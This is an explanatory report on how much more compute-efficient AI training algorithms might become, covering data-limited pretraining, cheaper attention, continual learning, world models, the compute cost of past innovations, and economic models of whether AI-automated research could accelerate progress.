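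When no more text is available, the compute-equivalent gain from a better algorithm can be infinite. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on 200 million tokens, the standard method's loss never fell below 3.75, and extra compute eventually raised it. Their ensembles reached a much lower loss, which the standard method could not match with any amount of compute. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a scaling law for both limited compute and limited text, which distinguishes runs that are short of compute from runs that are short of text or have too small a model.

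Frontier laboratories are probably somewhere in between. Suppose a laboratory has 10 trillion tokens of good text. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, an ordinary run would train a model with 500 billion parameters and take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The full Slowrun method would take a thousand times as much, or 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 60 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. No laboratory could do that, but it could use a milder version, with more passes, stronger weight decay and perhaps two or three models to distill into one. The full method is more practical for small, valuable collections such as clinical records, records of robots' movements or text in a language with few speakers.

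### Companies aiming for more

Investors are funding attempts at much larger gains than these. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco laboratory founded in late 2025, wants to train models on far less data. It estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as data-efficient as current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Its founders think closing that gap may require new loss functions, and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters used to train nearly all neural networks.

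The company raised $180 million in January 2026 and another $1 billion in October at a valuation of $6 billion, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026). It has no product on sale. It is writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and Asher Spector, one of the founders, said that getting even 10% more performance from each chip would be extremely valuable. That may be a good business, but it is a 1.1x gain, and achieving it would not show whether the larger idea works.

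Core Automation has a similar aim. Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, founded it to build models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. The Decoder reported that he was seeking $500 million to $1 billion. These gains are targets, and none has been measured yet. The investors may have seen private results, but even without them, a few billion dollars is a reasonable bet on a small chance of a hundredfold gain.

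### Cheaper attention

Two families of methods stop the cost of attention from growing with the square of the text's length.

Linear attention and its relatives, the state-space models, keep a memory of fixed size. In the simplest version, the model adds the current token's value v and key k to a table S, and reads the table with its query q:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, outputₜ = Sₜqₜ

A model with a fixed-size memory does the same amount of computation for each new token, however long the text is. But like an LSTM, it can't keep everything. Sparse attention keeps all the earlier tokens but reads only some of them. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, for example, uses a small calculation to pick out 2,048 earlier tokens and applies full attention only to those.

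At ordinary lengths, attention is a small part of the bill. A standard transformer with n layers of width d has about 12nd² parameters. Predicting one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, or 24nd². In a text of T tokens, each token has on average T/2 earlier ones to attend to, which adds about 2ndT. The comparisons therefore add T/(12d) to the cost of everything else. For a width of 4,096, which is typical of a model with about 7 billion parameters:

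| Text length in tokens | Attention's share of the compute | Gain for the whole run if attention becomes 10x cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 8% | 1.07x |
| 32,768 | 40% | 1.6x |
| 131,072 | 73% | 2.9x |
| 1,048,576 | 96% | 7.1x |

Larger models are wider, so attention takes an even smaller share of the compute. With a width of 16,384 and texts of 8,192 tokens, removing the comparisons between tokens would save only 4%. Developers do most pretraining on texts of several thousand tokens and switch to longer ones near the end. More efficient attention can't cut the compute for such a run tenfold unless the model also learns more from each token.

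Released models fit this pattern. In October 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion parameters that uses 3 billion for each token. It has three layers of linear attention for each layer of full attention. In Moonshot's own tests, it generated text up to six times faster than a version with full attention when the text was a million tokens long. In the company's smaller training runs, which compared loss at equal training compute, the gain was only about 1.16x.

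MiniMax, another Chinese company, used mostly linear attention, which needs less compute, in its M1 model but went back to full attention for M2 in 2025. It said that the weaknesses of hybrids in multi-step reasoning had become clear only at larger scale.

These methods matter more for using models than for training them, because a model spends much more of its time on attention when it reasons at length or reads long texts.

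### Learning after release

Current models stop changing when developers finish training them. A user can explain something in the prompt, but the model loses it when the conversation ends unless a program stores the text and supplies it again. Continual learning would let the model's parameters change as it works. Hassabis named it as one of the missing breakthroughs, and it is half of Core Automation's plan.

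The main obstacle is forgetting. Training on new material changes the parameters that hold old knowledge, and nothing in the new material preserves that knowledge. Developers usually mix in some of the old text to reduce forgetting.

In SEAL, a method that MIT researchers published in 2025, a model with 7 billion parameters read short passages, wrote its own study notes and trained on them. Reinforcement learning trained it to write notes that led to better answers. Afterwards, it correctly answered 47% of questions about the passages without seeing them again, compared with 33.5% when it had trained on the passages alone. But as it learned one passage after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

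The compute multiplier from continual learning is hard to estimate. If a developer wants to add 100 billion tokens of new text to a model trained on 15 trillion, training on the new text alone takes 150 times less compute than retraining on everything. If half the mixture has to be old text, it still takes 75 times less. But developers can already do this, as Kim and colleagues did with mathematics, so most of that saving isn't new. The larger benefit would be an assistant that gets better at a particular job over months, which no amount of pretraining can provide if the details of the job aren't in the training text.

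### Small recursive networks

A few tiny networks have done surprisingly well on ARC-AGI, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In 2025, the company Sapient Intelligence reported that its Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has only 27 million parameters, scored about 40% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1. Later that year, a researcher at Samsung published the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and scored about 45%.

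The Tiny Recursive Model keeps a draft answer y and a set of working notes z, and improves them by running the same small network again and again on the puzzle x:

z ← f(x, y, z), six times, then y ← f(y, z)

It does this three times in each round, for up to 16 rounds. The network has only two layers, but with repetition a puzzle can pass through the equivalent of 672. The design therefore reduces parameters much more than it reduces computation.

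ARC Prize, the organization that runs the puzzles, tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, and the model scored 32% on puzzles that its developers couldn't see. Its two-part design, which Sapient had modelled loosely on the brain, made little difference, since an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points. Repeatedly refining the answer mattered much more, and the first round of refinement added 13 points. The model had also trained on the worked examples that accompany the test puzzles, and ARC Prize found that most of its score came from this training rather than from what it had learned on other puzzles.

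These networks show that repetition can replace parameters on a narrow task. Comparing their size with a language model's is misleading, because they can't read a question in English or write a program.

The idea has had less success with language so far. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes language models that were trained on about 1 billion tokens and run some layers repeatedly. One or two runs through those layers made the best use of compute, both with fresh text and with 250 million tokens repeated four times. Slowrun contestants got some benefit from running layers up to four extra times, but they had little text and plenty of compute.

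### World models

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks predicting text is the wrong foundation. He argues that a system needs a model of how the world changes so it can predict the results of an action before taking it. He thinks people learn most of what they know about the physical world by watching and acting, and that very little of this knowledge is in text.

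Predicting every pixel of a video would waste effort on details that nobody can predict, such as the movement of leaves in the wind. LeCun's method, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary instead:

loss = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

Here x is the current observation, y is the next one, and a is any action taken in between. E turns each observation into a list of numbers, and P predicts the second list from the first. E could bring the loss to zero by turning every observation into the same list, so training has to prevent that.

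The best-known test is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and colleagues at Meta published in 2025. It has about 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on less than 62 hours of video from robots, it could control a robot arm in laboratories that weren't in its training data. It predicted the results of many possible actions and picked the action whose predicted result was closest to a picture of the goal. It succeeded in roughly 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an object and put it somewhere else.

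Sixty-two hours is very little robot data, so this result supports the claim that a model trained on video first needs less robot data afterwards. It doesn't show a gain over language models, because V-JEPA 2 and language models do different things. Nobody can say how much compute GPT-4o would need to match V-JEPA 2 at moving a cup. Stanciuc reports that LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026, which gives it the money to try a larger test.

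### Claimed and demonstrated gains

| Candidate | Claimed gain | Demonstrated gain | Largest scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay and ensembling (Kim and colleagues) | 5.17x less text | 3.75x less text, using much more compute | 200 million tokens for the 3.75x; up to 1.6 billion for the trend |
| The same methods in further mathematics training | 17.5x less text | 17.5x against a poorly tuned baseline | 3 billion parameters per model, 4 billion tokens |
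| Diffusion (Ni and colleagues) | More than 3x less text | About 1x when both sides use strong weight decay, in smaller models | 1.7 billion parameters, 10 billion unique tokens |
| NanoGPT Slowrun (Q Labs) | 10x less text | 10x by the organizers' estimate, for very roughly 1,000x the compute | 18 billion parameters in total, 100 million tokens |
| Core Automation | 100x less data, as a target | None published | None published |
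| Linear attention (Kimi Linear) | Up to 6x faster writing at a million tokens | About 1.16x in training compute, by the company's measurements | 48 billion parameters, 3 billion active |
| Continual learning (SEAL) | A new ability | 47% instead of 33.5% on questions about new passages | 7 billion parameters |
| Recursive networks | High puzzle scores with few parameters | 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million parameters |
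| World models (V-JEPA 2) | A new ability | 65% to 80% success at moving objects | 1.2 billion parameters |

None of these results shows a tenfold saving in training compute at any scale. The Slowrun comes closest to a tenfold gain of another kind, but it uses only 100 million tokens, about 1/150,000 of what Meta used for Llama 3 8B. The mathematics result is the one most worth repeating, with the new method and the baseline tuned equally carefully. If even half of its 17.5x gain held up, laboratories could use the method now on the specialized text they find hardest to get.

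## What it takes to find a large gain

Repeating the mathematics comparison fairly would need little compute, since its 73-billion-token run would take eight modern chips about five days. Showing that a method cuts the compute for a frontier training run tenfold needs far more, because the test requires runs close to that size.

### From a small test to a full run

A researcher usually tests a new idea by training a small model with it and comparing the result with the laboratory's current method. If the new method does better, the researcher trains models with both methods at several larger sizes, fits a scaling law to each, and predicts their losses in a full run. An idea that still looks good goes into a large trial with the other changes planned for the next model, and then into the model itself.

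Ideas fail at every stage. Some beat only a badly tuned baseline, as many new optimizers did. Others duplicate a benefit the current method already has, make a large network unstable, or slow the chips down so much that the run takes longer. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, said that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Anson Ho's newsletter for Epoch AI.

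Testing takes up most of a laboratory's computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 on final training runs, and the other 90% on experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Estimates for some Chinese companies are similar.

The number of ideas a laboratory can test depends on how large the tests have to be. Suppose a final run takes 10²⁶ FLOP and experiments get nine times as much compute. If the laboratory tests each idea at 10²⁰, 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, it can test about 8,000 ideas. If it has to continue to 10²⁵ FLOP to be sure, it can test about 80. Both numbers are upper limits, since the same compute also has to cover work on data and post-training.

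### When a better method looks worse

Scale-dependent gains are the hardest to find this way. As an illustration, suppose an old method and a new one reach the same loss at 10²¹ FLOP, but the new one improves faster with compute:

old reducible loss = (C/10²¹)^(−0.09)

new reducible loss = (C/10²¹)^(−0.11)

| Training compute (FLOP) | Old method's reducible loss | New method's reducible loss | Compute-equivalent gain |
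|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.86 | 2.14 | 0.2x |
| 10²⁰ | 1.23 | 1.29 | 0.6x |
| 10²¹ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1x |
| 10²³ | 0.66 | 0.60 | 2.8x |
| 10²⁶ | 0.35 | 0.28 | 13x |

At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the new method needs about five times as much compute as the old one to perform equally well, but it would give a 13x gain in a frontier run.

A patient researcher could notice the gain early, because the multiplier rises from 0.2x to 0.6x between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP. But it is hard to decide which ideas that do worse at small scale to test in a series of larger runs. The forecast is also sensitive to the new exponent. If it were 0.10 instead of 0.11 and the curves still crossed at 10²¹ FLOP, the gain at 10²⁶ FLOP would be 3.6x.

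With the two exponents swapped, the new method shows a 3.5x gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP but needs eight times as much compute as the old one at 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the failure that Paino described.

Curves do seem to cross in practice. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites a 2021 study of speech models in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small scale. Ho suspects that training on human feedback and training to reason would have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, though people could have thought of both ideas when GPT-2 was current. Conversely, Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering helps small training runs but that with enough compute it's best not to filter at all.

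### What past discoveries cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 pretraining innovations, all of which went into Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute for every model trained for the original paper.

| Innovation | Year | Compute for the original experiments (FLOP) |
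|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Rotary encoding of positions | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla scaling law | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

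The transformer was among the gains that took the least compute to find. One modern chip could do all the training in the original paper in a little over a day. The gain was also easy to see, at least in translation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* calculates that the larger of the original transformers performed about as well as a group of older models that had taken 50 times as much compute. The Chinchilla correction took 2,600 times as much compute to find as the transformer, though its gain was much smaller.

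Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation or otherwise needed no large training runs. Many of these nine still needed a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, a way of spreading the data structures used to train a model across many chips, was tested on machines with a combined speed of 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

The compute used for innovations that did need training runs grew about 2.5x a year (95% interval 1.9x to 3.4x). Barnett projected that the typical innovation would need 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028.

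He also asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a legal limit on compute. With only the compute used to train GPT-2, or only eight H100 chips, they could still have developed about half. He concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Barnett's catalogue suggests that a limit would matter more now. All eight innovations from 2024 used at least 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than GPT-2's training did, so none would have fitted under the limit. Researchers might have found ways to test them with less compute, and Barnett expects that scarcity would make people use compute more efficiently. But his figures leave out failed experiments, follow-up tests at larger scale and everything done inside closed laboratories. Finding and confirming an innovation probably takes at least several times as much compute as his figures show.

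### Returns to research effort

More effort can compensate for ideas becoming harder to find, and economists measure how well with a number called the returns to research, r:

efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

Doubling all the research effort that people have ever put into the problem multiplies efficiency by 2^r.

| r | Gain from doubling cumulative effort | Growth in cumulative effort needed for a 10x gain | Growth needed for a 100x gain |
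|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4x | 100x | 10,000x |
| 1 | 2x | 10x | 100x |
| 2 | 4x | 3.2x | 10x |

The value of r matters even more if AI systems do the research. Suppose every doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

If the first doubling takes 12 months and r is 0.5, the next two take 24 and 48 months, and a tenfold gain takes nine years. With r = 1, every doubling takes 12 months and a tenfold gain takes 40 months. With r = 2, the second doubling takes 8.5 months and the third takes 6, so a tenfold gain takes 28 months and a hundredfold gain takes 37. The efficiency predicted by the formula becomes infinite at 41 months, so something the formula leaves out would have to stop the process before then. An r above 1 is therefore the usual condition for a software intelligence explosion.

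When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the ratio of their growth rates:

r = ln(yearly growth in efficiency) / ln(yearly growth in research effort)

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, puts the growth of both efficiency and effort at 3x a year, which makes r equal to 1. The efficiency figure is the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, and the effort figure comes from the growth of laboratories' staff and the world's stock of AI chips.

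Uncertainty about software progress is enough to explain why published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. If research effort grows 3x a year and efficiency 10x, as Anson Ho now guesses, r is 2.1. If efficiency instead grows only 1.57x a year, the rate Patel and Han measured in small models, r is 0.41. Research effort is also hard to measure, because staff figures often include people who do no research and, as Tadepalli notes, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work.

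Ho makes two opposing corrections to the older estimates of r. Most assumed that software improves only 3x a year, so he thinks r should be several times higher. By the formula above, however, moving from 3x to 10x only about doubles r. His second correction lowers r to account for gains that came from larger training runs. In an example from Forethought, holding training compute constant halves both the rate of progress and r. If r starts at 1, doubling and then halving it leaves it almost exactly at the threshold.

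Ho doubts that an explosion will happen, but he sees about a 15% chance that software will improve 100,000-fold in a year once AI automates research.

### Can more researchers replace chips?

An AI system might supply a million researchers, but they would have to share the same chips for their experiments. Whether that matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace computation. In the standard formula, research effort F depends on labour L and experimental compute K:

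F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weights of one half are illustrative. If σ is 2, having 100 times as many researchers with the same chips raises research effort about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it raises effort only 1.98-fold, and adding more researchers could never raise it more than 2-fold. Careful researchers might choose better experiments or learn more from small ones, which would make σ high. But if every idea eventually needs a big test, σ is low.

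Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's research compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. If companies buy much more compute per employee when compute gets relatively cheaper, compute and labor are good substitutes. Their estimate was σ = 2.58.

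They then assumed that what matters is the number of experiments close in size to the company's biggest models. Compute got cheaper over the decade, but those models grew so fast that each such experiment got more expensive. This change gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

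The data are too limited to choose between the two models. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, which is what has to be measured to test the second model. The ratio may also be far off, since the estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. In one check, with compute prices calculated differently, even the first model gave σ = 0.89, which would make labour and compute complements.

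According to the paper, getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments would ease the bottleneck. If researchers can predict a frontier result from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many for the same compute. People already do some of this, so a fixed skill at extrapolating doesn't change the conclusion, but AI systems that kept getting better at it would. For scale-dependent gains, this skill means recognizing that a method improves faster with scale than existing methods while it still performs worse than they do.

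Progress sped up by itself in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but they cover only whether AI can replace human thinking in research. A shortage of chips for experiments could still prevent the acceleration.

### What AI researchers have achieved

AI systems are already good at some of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude tries to speed up the code that trains a small model. The speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to 52x in April 2026.

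This doesn't mean that Claude could make Anthropic's own training 52 times faster. The test starts with code that has a lot of room for improvement, while engineers have spent years optimizing the code for frontier runs. Better code also can't make chips exceed their peak speed, and speeding up one part of a system helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a training run consists of two parts that take equal time and one becomes 52 times faster, the whole run becomes 1.96 times faster.

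The evidence on overall progress is more modest. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration. Its engineers had earlier estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and faster coding doesn't speed up the experiments researchers have to wait for.

Claude has also improved at choosing what to do next. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Choosing well between options is closer to the skill needed for a large discovery than speeding up code, though it is easier than thinking of a new option.

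OpenAI is certainly using AI more to do research. In July 2026, it reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. A company chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's spending on such systems rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. These numbers measure what goes into the research, and a company could spend that much without finding anything important.

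The NanoGPT speedrun gives a better measure of results. The Decoder reports that METR interviewed two leading contestants and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. Both methods suggested that each 1% gain in speed took people roughly 16 hours, and the contestants said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. At that rate, the 33x speed-up achieved by early 2026 would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work by one person.

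METR then gave six AI models the code from a March 2026 record and up to $10,000 each. The models made only small contributions. People had already refined the code 78 times, so improving it was much harder than Anthropic's test and closer to what a frontier laboratory faces.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers an explanation for this pattern. It compares an AI system to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the lower branches. The robot can clear a neglected tree quickly, which looks impressive, but then contributes little until someone builds a taller robot. A 52x result on one task and almost no gain on another would both fit this model.

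### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and his co-authors combine several of these numbers into a test of whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. Two of them explain in a note for METR (2026) that they wanted to know whether to expect capabilities to grow faster. Their condition is:

r × (research gain per unit of ability) × (ability gain per unit of efficiency) > 1

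They measure ability on Epoch AI's capabilities index. A 2.7-fold increase in training compute raises a model's score by about 6.5 points, and they assume that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency does the same. With r = 1, the condition holds if each extra point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

To estimate how close the laboratories are to the threshold, the paper starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's engineers guessed, each point has added about 9% to their productivity. Reaching the threshold would have taken a 12-fold increase over the same 16 points. The paper concludes that progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration yet, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

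That conclusion is sensitive to r. With Ho's rate of 10x a year for software, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%. But the 9% is probably too high. Technical workers in METR's survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. Even those figures are the workers' own estimates. The paper also assumes that efficiency gains don't depend on scale, though it notes evidence against this.

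If an acceleration did begin, it might be brief. AI systems will probably help most with work that a computer can check easily, such as making code run faster. A new architecture is harder to check because testing it may require a large training run. The paper therefore predicts growth spurts, in which one kind of algorithm improves quickly until another becomes the bottleneck. It also suggests that AI could plausibly speed up narrow improvements while remaining worse at major breakthroughs, such as learning efficiently in unfamiliar settings. A narrow system might still find such a method by accident while trying to improve its benchmark scores.

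### Data for automated research

AI researchers may also run short of data. Forethought argued in September 2026 that this would slow an intelligence explosion but wouldn't stop it from accelerating. Researchers can run more experiments on the same text, and better algorithms get the same ability from less data.

Forethought expects one delay from what it calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer partly from the millions of articles, tutorials and programs people have written about it. If an AI system invented a replacement, the next system would have only a few papers to learn it from. Current models learn badly from so little material, so the next system might be a worse researcher than its predecessor. A laboratory could have AI systems write thousands of explanations and examples, but that would take compute.

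The other delay comes when training data reaches the ceiling of human quality. Forethought thinks both problems would make each stage of progress harder by roughly the same proportion, and would be surprised if they more than doubled the total time.

The acceleration could disappear if data problems delayed later doublings of efficiency by a larger proportion than earlier ones. In the earlier example with r = 2, successive doublings took 12, 8.5 and 6 months. If data problems made each one 50% longer, they would take 18, 13 and 9 months, so each would still be faster than the last. But if the first doubling was unaffected, the second took 50% longer and the third took 125% longer, they would take 12, 13 and 13.5 months, and progress would no longer accelerate. Forethought gives reasons why the proportional delay should stay constant, but nobody has measured it.

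If better text explains most past gains, as Beren Millidge argues, AI systems that only improve algorithms would be working on the smaller source of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists this among the best arguments against an acceleration in AI progress, and suggests that filtering pretraining text was a one-time boost. But AI systems could also automate much of the data work, as Ryan Greenblatt argues about filtering, and they may learn to build good practice problems for reinforcement learning.

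Forethought is much less confident about the period before AI can do the research. Laboratories have plenty of code to train on but few records of how good researchers choose their experiments, and skills learned by reinforcement learning still transfer poorly to other tasks. Laboratories may therefore have to record researchers' screens or build separate practice tasks for most parts of the job. Forethought accepts that this could significantly delay automated research.
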